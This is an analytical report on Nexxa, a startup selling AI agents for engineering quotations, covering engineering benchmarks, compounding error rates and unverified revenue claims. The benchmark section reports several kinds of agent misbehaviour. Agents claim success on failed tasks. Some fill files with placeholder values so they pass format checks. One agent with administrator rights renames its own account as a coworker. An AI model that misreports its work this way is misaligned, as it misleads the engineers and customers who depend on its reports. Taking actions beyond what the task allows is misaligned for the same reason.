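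The reviewer's catch rate matters as much as the agent's accuracy. If an agent enters 1,000 values and ten are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves two, while one who catches 45% leaves five or six. A company can raise the catch rate by having the reviewer read the most important values from the drawing before seeing the agent's answer, but this uses up some of the time the agent saves.

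### A wrong quotation and a wrong drawing

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example of the metalworking company, an agent read a plate's thickness as 6 millimetres instead of 8, which reduced the company's profit on the order by about $450. The error put nobody in danger because the company still made the plates 8 millimetres thick.

Now suppose that the agent makes the same mistake on a construction drawing for a walkway, and the workshop cuts the plates to 6 millimetres. The load that a flat plate can carry in bending rises with the square of its thickness:

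*strength compared with the original design: (6 ÷ 8)² = 0.56*

If the engineer designed the walkway to carry 1.5 times the heaviest expected load, the thinner plates can carry only 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84 times that load. They may hold for years under ordinary use and then give way when a maintenance crew brings in heavy equipment. The metalworking company would probably find the mistake in its quotation when it bought the steel.

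A company can treat errors in quotations as an ordinary business cost. If one quotation in 100 contains a $450 mistake, the average loss is $4.50 per quotation. Ten minutes of checking by a US industrial engineer on the median wage costs about $8.10. On these assumed figures, it would be cheaper to let the agent send small, routine quotations without approval and have engineers check only the large or unusual ones. Customers may therefore press Nexxa to relax its promise that an engineer approves everything.

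An engineer who seals the walkway drawing cannot make that trade. Suppose the drawing used to take ten hours. With an agent, the engineer might spend one hour setting the constraints and four hours checking the loads, dimensions and local rules. That saves half the time, but a faster agent would save almost no more, because the engineer's own work takes up nearly all the remaining hours.

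## Can AI agents do engineering work reliably?

Nexxa has not published a test of its agents, and no independent one seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from four 2026 benchmarks that cover work similar to that of Nexxa's customers. In each, researchers give several AI models a set of tasks and score the results. The benchmarks test general models without the adaptations Nexxa makes for each customer, so they show Nexxa's starting point and where a specialist could improve on it.

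### Tasks in 26 engineering programs

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the four, contains 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, including AutoCAD, SolidWorks for mechanical design and Revit for building design. Experts took the tasks from user guides, forums and textbooks and built a reference solution for each. In some tasks, the agent has to model a part or run a simulation. In others, it has to work from a drawing, choose a suitable program, or carry a design through several programs in turn.

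A checking program reopens the files the agent delivers and measures their contents. In most tasks, the agent passes only if its files meet every requirement. One agent failed a camera mount task because it left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a hole where at most 0.1 was allowed. When a task asks for the best possible design, such as the lightest part, any design that meets the basic requirements earns partial credit. The overall score is the average across tasks, out of 100.

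Gao and colleagues selected 306 of the tasks and gave them to seven models, each at its highest reasoning effort:

| Model | Overall score | Command line | Graphical interface | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 48.6 | 40.5 | $18.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 47.9 | 28.6 | $9.57 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 35.3 | 16.6 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 37.2 | 14.2 | $2.08 |
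| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 48.3 | 2.0 | $0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 16.7 | $5.85 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 31.5 | 1.0 | $0.44 |

All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks, and only 30 tasks were solved by all seven. The models did best in 3D graphics and worst in preparing instructions for machine tools, where none scored above 12.5. That weakness is a concern for Nexxa because it sells to manufacturers.

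Agents can do some of this work well. In AutoCAD, one agent operating the screen laid out 23 staggered tube holes and saved a drawing with the correct positions and sizes. Untapped Ventures' claim that Nexxa's agents work directly in AutoCAD is therefore plausible for a well-defined task. The comparison with a human engineer is much harder to support.

When the two best models failed, they usually reported that the job was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87% of its failed runs and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. Across all seven models, agents reported failure in only about 3% of failed runs. For a customer, a false report of success is worse than an agent that gives up, because an engineer then has to find the mistake in a file that looks complete.

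### The screen and the command line

Every model scored lower through the graphical interface. There, an agent has to find and operate each control, whereas on the command line it can build a whole part with one script and read any error message as text. Claude Opus 5 averaged 108 turns (calls to the model) and $29.20 per task in the graphical interface, compared with 34 turns and $8.96 on the command line. More than half of all failures in the graphical interface came from running out of turns, even though the usual limit was twice as high as on the command line.

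The two groups contain different tasks, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. But the gap appears for all seven models, from 8 points for Claude Opus 5 to 46 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

This matters for Nexxa because a program too old to have an API often has no useful command line either. The models' training data also probably includes manuals and tutorials for AutoCAD or Revit, but nobody publishes tutorials for a contractor's in-house estimating program. Entering a quotation is easier than modelling a part, though, because the agent fills in labelled boxes and never has to rotate a view or select the correct face of a solid. A score of 40 for on-screen engineering design is therefore a poor guide to performance on data entry, which may be much better.

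Customers that keep their drawings on site have a harder choice because they need an open model that can run on their own computers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on command-line tasks but completed only three of the 148 screen tasks. Kimi K3, the other open model, scored 16.7 on the screen tasks. Nexxa's own vision models could be most useful to these customers, even if the best closed models make them unnecessary for others.

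Gao and colleagues also tried to make the screen easier for three of the models by adding an accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on the screen, originally meant for tools such as screen readers. It reduced the number of turns but raised the cost by 51% to 148%, and only one model's score improved. Putting the reference drawing directly in the instructions was simpler and worked better. The agent no longer had to find and open the drawing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on drawing tasks rose from 15.0 to 31.7. A supplier can make that change cheaply. Nexxa may already do so, since its system reads a customer's documents before an agent starts work in the customer's software.

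### Carrying work from one program to another

Nexxa presents its agents as a layer that connects fragmented software, but the seven models did worst on tasks that spanned several programs. Only 6 of 168 runs (3.6%) on these tasks succeeded. All six used the command line, and none of the 84 runs that used the graphical interface succeeded.

In a typical task, the agent exports the dimensions of a circuit board from one program, builds an enclosure in a second, checks the clearances in a third and produces an image in a fourth. A small mistake in one transfer can ruin every later step. One agent produced all 18 required files but misnamed a table column, so the checking program could not read the diameter of a hole. In another run, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into SolidWorks. The agent corrected the units, the program crashed, and the error returned with the next import.

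Four of these tasks also have a version that lets the agent choose its own tools and requires only the final design. Agents failed all 28 runs of the original version but succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of the free version. Gao and colleagues conclude that the transfers between programs are the main obstacle. But some of the difference comes from the number of files required, which is 18 in the original version and one in the free version. In one original run, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a 478-byte log when the minimum was 500, and failed before the checker had looked at its design. The 3.6% probably understates how often the agents produced a usable design.

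Forward-deployed engineers could prevent many of these failures. They can settle the column names, units and file formats once and write ordinary code for the transfer, so an agent doesn't have to get them right every time. This is a good argument for a specialist. But the free version suggests that agents do better with tools they choose themselves, and Nexxa's customers want the work done in the programs they already have.

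### Building projects with clear instructions

A second benchmark, *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gives a much more favourable picture. It uses eight building-engineering projects that practitioners had already completed. One involved predicting how many people would be in a building the next day, and another involved planning when to run a building's equipment to shift its energy use. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol in a total of 414 runs.

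With clear instructions, the agents averaged 78 out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers. A run took about 9 minutes and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each project.

The engineers succeeded on 100% of the tasks and the agents on 79%, but the researchers accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed, so the engineers could not have failed. The agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks, but on two of those the engineer scored only 27 and 56, because the pass mark was close to the engineer's own result.

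The 9 minutes also exclude the time a person needs to write the instructions and check the result. Writing the instructions took a median of 65 minutes, which brings the total to about 74 minutes before any checking, still less than a sixth of the shortest engineering job. But the people who wrote the instructions had already finished the project and knew what a good answer looked like, so instructions for a new job would probably take longer to write.

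### The value of instructions and of expertise

For each Buildrix task, the practitioner first wrote a request as if to a colleague. An AI reviewer then asked questions until seven points were clear, including the input data, the files to deliver and how the result would be scored. On comparable runs, agents averaged 27 points with the original request and 75 with the clarified one, and the success rate rose from 5% to 76%.

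A large part of this improvement concerns the form of the answer. In one task, nine runs by Claude models collected the correct weather data but failed because their files lacked columns for the coordinates, which the original request had not mentioned. Other agents delivered one combined file when the checker expected seven daily ones. A colleague could correct either mistake in minutes, but in an automated system a missing column can stop the next program, as it did in EngiWorld.

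The result supports Nexxa's practice of having its engineers learn a customer's work before they build anything. None of the eight original requests was complete, although seven came from people who said they build AI agents. An estimator at a metalworking company would probably leave out more. But an AI model asked the clarifying questions, over a median of 16 rounds per task. A customer could have a general model conduct the same interview for very little money. A forward-deployed engineer would still be better able to notice what the estimator does but never thinks to mention.

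Jiang and colleagues then added the practitioners' advice, such as recommended procedures, common mistakes and example code. The mean score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. The advice raised the score in 40 of 142 matched pairs of runs, lowered it in 59 and made no difference in 43.

The heat-pump task shows that good advice can limit an agent's performance. In 15 of the 18 runs with the practitioner's method, the agent followed it step by step and matched the practitioner's score of 94.4. In 11 runs, the agent instead examined the errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the method had missed, and scored between 99.5 and 100.

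This seems to weaken the case for specialisation, since Nexxa hopes to capture what experienced engineers know. Part of the case would still hold if, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, knowledge may help when it defines what the result must satisfy and hurt when it prescribes a method. A customer's unwritten demand for tighter tolerances defines the result, so the agent needs to know about it, but the estimator's way of calculating a price may be less worth copying. Eight tasks are too few to settle this, but Nexxa could test it for each customer by running the agent on old enquiries with and without the estimator's advice.

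Buildrix also found that several agents filled the required files with placeholder values when a simulator or data source was unavailable. Nine runs on the weather task earned 50 points this way because the format was correct. A rule in Nexxa's console that blocks estimates with empty fields would not catch such a file. The console would also have to confirm that the simulation had run, or that a price had come from the database.

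### Design files and construction documents

*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is narrower than EngiWorld and tests only on-screen work. It tested seven models on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source mechanical design program. GPT-5.4 completed the most tasks, 17.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 16.0% and Kimi K2.6 with 7.5%. The other four models completed 1.5% or less. A human expert completed 87%. No model completed any of the 20 tasks in machining, physical simulation and technical drawing.

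In a follow-up on 50 of the tasks, the models could use only a terminal. The leading models' scores stayed about the same, but the most common failure was now a file with the wrong internal structure. A design file normally records the steps that produced a part, so an engineer can later change details such as the depth of a hole. The agents' scripts often produced files that engineers could not edit this way.

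EngiWorld's results favour the command line, but a fast script may leave the customer's staff with a part they have to rebuild if they need to revise the design later. A carefully written script can preserve the design steps, so a supplier could probably solve this problem by testing for it.

The fourth benchmark, *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), tests how well agents read documents. It has 196 tasks built from the drawings and specifications of real construction projects. In many of them, experts had planted an error, such as a reference to a drawing that does not exist, and the agent had to find it. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave partial credit.

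With only standard tools, the models scored between 67 and 83 on finding the right drawing. But when they had to judge whether a contractor's documents complied with the project's requirements, none scored above 23.1, even with extra tools. They tended to report problems that were not there.

One test is directly relevant to Nexxa's claim to interpret technical drawings. Agents had to check whether a note described the component it pointed to. They nearly always found the error when the text alone revealed it, but their average score was 5% when they had to follow a line across the drawing from the note to the component. Matching a dimension to the right edge takes the same skill. In 77% of runs, the agents used a tool that turns a page into plain text and loses most of the layout. Newer models may do better.

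AEC-Bench is also the most direct test of specialised tools. The researchers gave the same models software from the company Nomic that converts drawings into structured text, layout and references. Average scores rose by 32 points on technical questions about a detail, 21 points on conflicts between drawings and specifications, and 19 points on finding drawings. The tools did little for tasks that required tracing. Specialised tools can therefore add a lot to a general model when the difficulty is finding information. Three of the four researchers work at Nomic and have an interest in this conclusion, but the team published the tasks and code so others can repeat the test.

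### Why the benchmarks disagree

| Benchmark | Work tested | How the agents worked | Rule for scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngiWorld | Design, simulation and manufacturing | Screen or command line | Mostly all or nothing | Best model 44.7 out of 100 |
| Buildrix | Calculation and data analysis for buildings | Command line | Points, with a separate pass mark | Average 78, with 79% of runs passing |
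| CADWorld | Mechanical design | Screen | All or nothing | Best model 17.5% |
| AEC-Bench | Review of construction documents | Command line | Partial credit | Best scores from 23.1 to 100, depending on the task |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 79% of its Buildrix runs with clear instructions but scored only 38.6 on EngiWorld, so differences between models cannot explain the gap between the two. The kind of work is a more likely reason. The Buildrix tasks mostly require calculations and data analysis, which an agent can do in its own code, while EngiWorld requires exact geometry, often in a particular program. The Buildrix instructions also went through many rounds of clarification.

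Model age matters more for CADWorld and AEC-Bench, which both tested older models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0% of the CADWorld tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 40.5 on EngiWorld's screen tasks. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the tasks differ and EngiWorld allowed more turns.

Partial credit can also greatly change a result. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks in ordinary desktop software, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when every check had to pass, according to a Steel.dev leaderboard. Customers also differ in whether they can use partly correct work. An estimate with nine of ten fields correct saves an engineer some typing if someone reviews it, but if the wrong field is the price and nobody reviews it, the estimate is worse than having none.

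The benchmarks suggest that an agent preparing a quotation should do well at the calculation, less well at reading a complicated drawing, and worst at moving the results between programs through their graphical interfaces.

### Errors in the scoring

The checking programs make mistakes too. Zihan Dong, who led the work on CADWorld, also led an audit of 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. The audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the checker had rejected a valid solution. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, for example because the agent needed a search engine that no longer worked.

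The audit covered none of the four engineering benchmarks. If the same share of Claude Opus 5's failures on EngiWorld were really successes, its score would rise from 44.7 to about 53, but the model would still fail nearly half the time.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it cannot measure how often a benchmark accepts bad work. Gao and colleagues tested EngiWorld's checkers on 42 faulty submissions, and the checkers rejected them all. But these were easy to catch, because each was either empty or contained a report without a design.

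The audit's diagnosis of the genuine failures may be more useful to Nexxa than its error rate. Only 14% came from errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. Poor planning caused 35%, and failing to check results or respond to them caused 39%. One agent clicked the same button 27 times although the screen never changed. If the pattern holds in engineering software, Nexxa's vision models, which help an agent find the right control, address one of the smaller problems.

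### Results from newer models

AI companies have released stronger models since these tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a given control in a screenshot of professional software, compared with 76.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On BenchCAD, which tests models on code for 3D parts, Astra scored 95.9% and Sol 83.3%. Astra's lead was smaller on the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where it scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7% with partial credit.

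Astra would therefore probably beat GPT-5.6 Sol on EngiWorld, but by how much is hard to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3% on BenchCAD but only 42.6 on EngiWorld's computer-aided design tasks, so a model can write good code for parts and still struggle to deliver a finished design in a given program.

No results on the four engineering benchmarks seem to exist yet for Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for designing hardware components and creating simulations, which shows its intended use but is little evidence that it is reliable. The scores above are best read as a recent minimum for how well general models perform.

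### How errors accumulate over a long task

Even a very accurate agent can fail often if a task has many steps. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability *p*, that an error at one step does not affect the others, and that nobody corrects anything. The chance that all *N* steps are right is then:

*chance of a run without errors = pᴺ*

| Reliability per step | All 40 steps right | All 200 steps right |
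|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 98% |

If entering one quotation takes 40 steps, as assumed earlier, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would get about a third of quotations wrong. Over 200 steps, raising that accuracy to 99.9% would turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, though a short demonstration would hardly reveal the difference.

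Real agents can do worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models completed an average of 76.3% of short tasks but only 52.1% of very long ones. The formula predicted that one of them, Qwen3 30B, would complete 33% of long tasks, but it completed 22%. The paper attributes this gap to an agent's tendency to stick to a wrong idea.

Researchers disagree about whether agents also become less accurate as a run goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that long tasks fail because one early mistake goes uncaught. Both accounts could be true of the same run, because if an agent misreads a plate's thickness at the start, every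 later step that uses the number will be wrong.

Checks and retries can change the odds considerably. Suppose that a check after each step catches a share *c* of the errors, and the agent then tries that step once more with the same chance of success:

*reliability with a check = p + (1 − p) × c × p*

The first term covers steps that are right at once, and the second covers errors that the check catches and the retry corrects. With *p* at 99%, the results are:

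| Share of errors caught | Reliability per step | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 13% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 96% |

A check that catches 90% of a model's errors helps almost as much as a model that makes 90% fewer errors. This is encouraging for Nexxa, which can add checks without building a better model. But when a check catches an error, retrying only helps if the agent can produce a different result. An agent that misreads a smudged 8 as a 6 may do so again, in which case it should ask the engineer.

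Agents also have to act on what a check finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by systems that, like Nitro, combine several agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which a check worked, but it does show that adding a second agent does not guarantee that errors will be corrected.

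Some mistakes also remain after a retry. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information over the company's chat system. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's name. An agent that prepares quotations should therefore have its work checked before it sends anything, and its account should not have administrator rights.

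The placement of checks also affects how many steps the agent must run. Suppose each step of the 200-step task succeeds 99% of the time, the checks are perfect, and the agent can safely repeat steps. If it checks only at the end and starts again after each failure, it needs an average of 7.5 attempts, or about 1,490 steps. If it checks after every 20 steps and repeats only the faulty stage, it needs an average of about 245 steps. Forward-deployed engineers who know that a plate's weight must match the title block, or that a price should be close to last year's, can place such checks where they catch errors early.

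## What the reported savings and revenue show about the business

Checks like these take engineers' time, and Nexxa can afford that time only if customers save enough to pay for it. The company and its accelerator have published a handful of figures on savings and growth:

| Claim | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% less engineering work on estimates and proposals | Nitro release, September 2025 | Hours before and after, and the typical saving |
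| Work with more than 15 lighting organisations | Nitro release, September 2025 | How many pay, and how much |
| Matikon can handle enquiries faster | Nitro release, September 2025 | Any measurement |
| Annual contract value tripled in each of two quarters | Pre-seed release, July 2025 | The starting amount |
| Revenue up more than 700% in six months | Nitro release, September 2025 | The starting amount |
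| "0 to 980K in 9 months" | a16z speedrun, undated | The unit and the dates |
| Plan to raise revenue tenfold in 2026 | Seed announcement, January 2026 | The 2025 revenue and the result |

Nobody outside Nexxa and its backers seems to have confirmed any of these numbers. SiliconANGLE's report on the seed round repeated the names of Siemens and Matikon but added no results from either. Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that Nexxa does not disclose its revenue, and searches turn up no customer case study or 2026 revenue figure.

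### What an 80% saving is worth

Nexxa attributes the 80% saving to "Fortune 100 customers". Fortune's main list ranks American companies by revenue, so it excludes Siemens, which is German. Matikon is almost certainly too small to be on it. Unless Nexxa meant a different list, its best result comes from customers it has not named.

The "up to" figure also doesn't show the average saving. If one customer saved 80% and nine others saved 20%, the claim would be true, but the average would be 26%.

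The saving applies only to estimates and proposals, which may be a small part of an engineer's week. If they take 25% of all hours, the calculation is:

*share of all hours saved = 25% × 80% = 20%*

In a department of ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week, quotations would take 100 of the 400 hours, and the agents would reduce that to 20. Nexxa hasn't said whether its figure includes the time engineers spend reviewing the agents' work. If it doesn't, and review takes 30 hours a week, the department would save 50 hours instead of 80, or 12.5% of its time.

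At the median US wage for industrial engineers, $48.63 an hour, a 20% saving is worth about $18,700 a year for each engineer, assuming 48 working weeks. A customer that pays Nexxa $300,000 a year would need 16 engineers to recover the money, or 26 after subtracting review time. At $100,000 a year it would need six, or nine after review. Employers also pay for benefits and office space, so each hour saved is worth more than the wage and fewer engineers would be needed. A company that answers more enquiries may also win more orders, and the profit on those orders could easily exceed the saving in wages.

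An 80% cut is plausible for some tasks. *LEDucation Speaker Series*, from US Lighting Trends, describes a talk at a lighting trade show that said AI cuts turnaround time by 50% to 80% for submittals, the packages of product data that a contractor sends to a building's designers for approval. But turnaround time includes waiting as well as work. A request may wait in an inbox for two days and then take two hours to answer. Software that starts on it immediately removes the two-day wait, even if it saves the engineer only half an hour.

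Nexxa's latest claim about savings has a similar problem. In *Nexxa.AI to Debut New Lighting Capabilities at LEDucation 2026* (2026), the company reported "hours compressed into minutes" for its lighting customers. That could describe cutting a two-hour task to 50 minutes or to five.

InstaLILY, which also sells AI agents, publishes more detail than Nexxa. Its *Case studies* page describes 12 deployments, with the situation before and after each. At a distributor of industrial automation products, the typical quotation used to take three to four hours to go out, and the agents handled about 1,500 quotations in their first month. These customers are anonymous too, and the example compares a response time with a volume, so it doesn't show how much faster the distributor became. A useful case study from Nexxa would compare the same measure before and after deployment, such as engineer hours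 per quotation, including review and corrections.

### The lighting programme and Matikon

Nexxa's work in lighting grew out of a programme for early users. In August 2025, *AI Startup Nexxa.ai Launches Early Adopter Program for Forward-Thinking Lighting Reps* (2025) invited lighting agencies, which sell manufacturers' products to building projects, to try software that counts the lights on a drawing, makes layout diagrams and prepares quotations. Five weeks later, Nexxa said it was "collaborating with" more than 15 lighting organisations.

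Some of those organisations may have been paying for the software while others tested it for free. Discounts are common in such programmes. In March 2026, for example, the trade site Inside Lighting (2026) carried another supplier's offer of lower prices to the first ten lighting agencies to join its scheme. Nexxa has not published its terms.

In *Nexxa.ai Expands Early Adopter Program Following Strong Industry Response* (2025), Nexxa looked for a new group of firms to join the programme in 2026 and wrote that the first group had "validated" the reduction in manual work. It gave no figures and named no participants. It also said the programme launched in October, although it had announced it in August.

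Matikon is the only named customer whose chief executive has described why it bought the technology. Sascha Dressel said in Nexxa's Nitro release that Matikon was receiving more enquiries, and more complex ones, while its customers expected faster answers. Dressel added that with Nexxa's technology, "we can immediately accelerate our inquiry handling". This confirms that Matikon had a problem and decided to use Nexxa, but Dressel was describing what Matikon expected to gain. Wehn told Pulse 2.0 that both Matikon and Siemens had integrated Nexxa into their production environments by early 2026, but did not mention results.

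The comment from Siemens is weaker evidence of a benefit. In Nexxa's pre-seed release, Mario Mattern, who manages partnerships and startups at Siemens' rail business, Siemens Mobility, saw "strong potential" in Nexxa and called its ability to connect with existing software relevant to Siemens' customers and partners. Mattern did not mention Siemens using the agents itself.

### Growth from an unknown starting point

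Growth rates mean little without the dollar amounts behind them. Tripling for two quarters in a row multiplies the value of a company's contracts by nine. Nexxa could have gone from $10,000 to $90,000, which might be one small customer, or from $100,000 to $900,000, which would be much more impressive.

The revenue claim from September 2025 works out at roughly the same speed. A 700% increase over six months means revenue grew to eight times its starting level, or about 41% a month. Nexxa reported 90% growth in August, so the other five months averaged about 33%. A single contract could explain the August increase if, for example, Nexxa earned $20,000 in July and then added a customer paying $18,000 a month, or $216,000 a year.

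Nexxa's two growth claims can't be multiplied to get 72-fold growth, because the same contract can count toward both. The first claim measures annual contract value, which rises when a customer signs, while the second measures revenue, which a company normally records as it does the work. If a customer signed a $240,000 contract in May and work started in July, contract value would rise by $240,000 in May, and monthly revenue would rise by $20,000 from July.

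Contract value and revenue can also grow at very different rates. Palantir's revenue rose 96% in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), but *Palantir Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the growth in total contract value at only 6%.

The profile by a16z speedrun gives the closest thing to an absolute figure, "0 to 980K", without a currency. The profile also mentions "rapidly growing contracted revenue", so the figure is probably the annual value of signed contracts in dollars. It reports threefold growth every quarter. If the figure tripled in each of three quarters, it started at about $36,000.

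dyb describes Nexxa's contracts as six-figure, which means at least $100,000 each. Fifteen such contracts would total at least $1.5 million, well above 980K. Either the 980K figure predates the count of lighting organisations, or many of those organisations were paying less than $100,000, and perhaps nothing.

If the 980K was annual revenue in dollars, a tenfold rise would bring it to $9.8 million. That requires growth of 21% a month, about half the pace Nexxa reported in 2025. Tripling every quarter for another year would have brought revenue to $79 million, so Nexxa's plan already assumed that growth would slow.

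Nexxa has not specified how it would measure the tenfold rise either. If its monthly revenue grew by the same percentage each month, from $82,000 in December 2025 to $817,000 in December 2026, its revenue for 2026 would total only about $4.2 million. Multiplying the December 2026 figure by 12 would give $9.8 million.

An annual rate of $9.8 million would take 33 customers at $300,000 each or 98 at $100,000. Nexxa named two customers in January 2026 and said that others were under non-disclosure agreements, so it may have many more. Its recent recruitment suggests that it expects more work. Simplify lists 16 open jobs, and Built In shows openings for forward-deployed engineers in France, Germany and Canada. But job advertisements are weak evidence of growth, because they cost little to post and companies also use them to replace people who leave.

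### What one deployment costs

The value of this growth depends on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. A company that sells finished software spends very little to serve one more customer, but Nexxa builds a system for each one, so its largest direct cost is probably its engineers' time.

That time is expensive. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reported a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 for forward-deployed engineers, compared with about $145,000 for traditional software engineers. Nexxa's *Forward Deployed Engineer* advertisement gives no salary, but similar jobs listed beside it offer $150,000 to $230,000. With benefits, taxes and travel, $250,000 a year per engineer is a reasonable assumption.

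The following example compares two invented customers. One takes six months of an engineer's time and the other takes six weeks. Each also costs Nexxa $45,000 a year for AI models, hosting and support.

| First year | Six months of work | Six weeks of work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $125,000 | $29,000 |
| Models, hosting and support | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Gross profit on a $300,000 contract | $130,000 (43%) | $226,000 (75%) |
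| Gross profit on a $100,000 contract | Loss of $70,000 | $26,000 (26%) |

Both $300,000 customers are profitable before Nexxa pays for sales, research and management. The six-month customer loses money in the first year at $100,000. If it renews and needs no more building, Nexxa earns $55,000 in the second year but is still $15,000 short overall. The customer becomes profitable only in the third year, so a few early cancellations could wipe out the gain from customers who stay.

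Deployment time also limits growth. To serve 33 new customers in a year, Nexxa would need about 17 engineers if each deployment took six months, but only four if each took six weeks. Seventeen engineers would be more than half of a 30-person company.

Reusing work from one customer can shorten setup for the next. Suppose the first customer's six months consist of four weeks learning its work, nine connecting the agents to its estimating program, nine teaching them to read its documents, and four writing rules and testing. A second customer with the same program and similar documents could skip most of the 18 weeks of connecting and teaching. That would leave about eight weeks, which AI coding tools might reduce to six.

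This may explain why Nexxa has put so much effort into lighting. Lighting agencies do similar jobs with similar documents, so Nexxa can reuse work done for one agency at the next. It could reuse much less when moving from a car-parts supplier to a railway. But concentrating on one repeatable task puts Nexxa in more direct competition with specialists such as Parspec and reduces its need for the custom engineering that is supposed to set it apart.

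The main argument for forward-deployed engineers is that AI models alone do not solve a company's problem. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology job site Dice, told Fore that companies struggle to connect models to their own data, systems and ways of working. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell some of the best models, and all four are hiring for the role, which they would have less reason to do if those models worked well in every company without help.

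The same hiring is a problem for Nexxa. Between January and August 2026, advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose more than 1,000% from a year earlier, compared with 13% for technology jobs as a whole, and Anthropic pays up to $400,000 for some of these roles. Short deployments would also reduce the effect of rising salaries on Nexxa. If an engineer cost it $400,000, the gross margin on the $300,000 contract would fall from 43% to 18% for the six-month deployment, but only from 75% to 70% for the six-week one.

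### Palantir's example

Palantir made this way of selling software famous, and its accounts show how expensive it can be and how profitable it can become. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), filed before it listed its shares, reports revenue of $742.6 million for 2019 and a net loss of $579.6 million. Without share-based pay, Palantir would still have lost $337.7 million.

Palantir's gross margin was a healthy 67% that year, but sales and marketing cost almost as much as its gross profit, as Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) pointed out. Palantir warned that its sales took considerable time and expense. Gross margin can therefore make a business of this kind look more profitable than it is. If a company's engineers build a free trial system and the company counts their pay as a sales cost, the trial does not reduce gross margin.

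Palantir then cut the work each customer required. In the second quarter of 2020, it took an average of 14 days to install its software and begin working with a customer, less than a fifth of the time a year earlier. Its engineers also handled more than twice as many software upgrades a week. Palantir credited its better results mainly to higher revenue and to needing fewer engineers, for less time, on each installation. The 14 days end when work with the customer begins, so they don't show how soon the customer saved money, and Nexxa's promise of deployment "in weeks" doesn't show that either.

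The later figures are far better:

| Palantir | 2019 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $742.6 million in the year | $1.2 billion in the quarter |
| Average revenue per customer | $5.6 million in the year | $1.3 million in the quarter |
| Gross margin | 67% | 84%, without share-based pay |
| Profit | Net loss of $579.6 million | Adjusted operating margin of 51% |

The 2025 revenue figures come from Mohanty and Panda (2025), who counted 911 customers, up from 125 in the first half of 2020. The margins come from Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The two gross margins are not fully comparable because the later one excludes share-based pay. By the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's adjusted operating income had reached $1.43 billion, about 62% of its $2.31 billion in revenue.

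Nexxa's supporters can take this as evidence that a company can start with expensive custom work and end with ordinary software margins. But the size of Palantir's contracts makes the comparison much less favourable. Its average customer paid $1.3 million a quarter in 2025, or about $5.2 million a year. That was only slightly less than in 2019, so Palantir gained many more customers without moving to small contracts. A year of one engineer's work, at $250,000, takes up about 5% of $5.2 million but 83% of a $300,000 contract. Nexxa would have to be far more efficient than Palantir was at the same stage.

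Palantir told investors in 2020, "We do not sell features, tools, or one-off custom applications." Its engineers adapted two main platforms to each customer. Nexxa, by contrast, promises bespoke systems built from shared components in its February 2026 article. The difference may be partly marketing, but Nexxa will come closer to Palantir's margins only if shared components make up most of each system.

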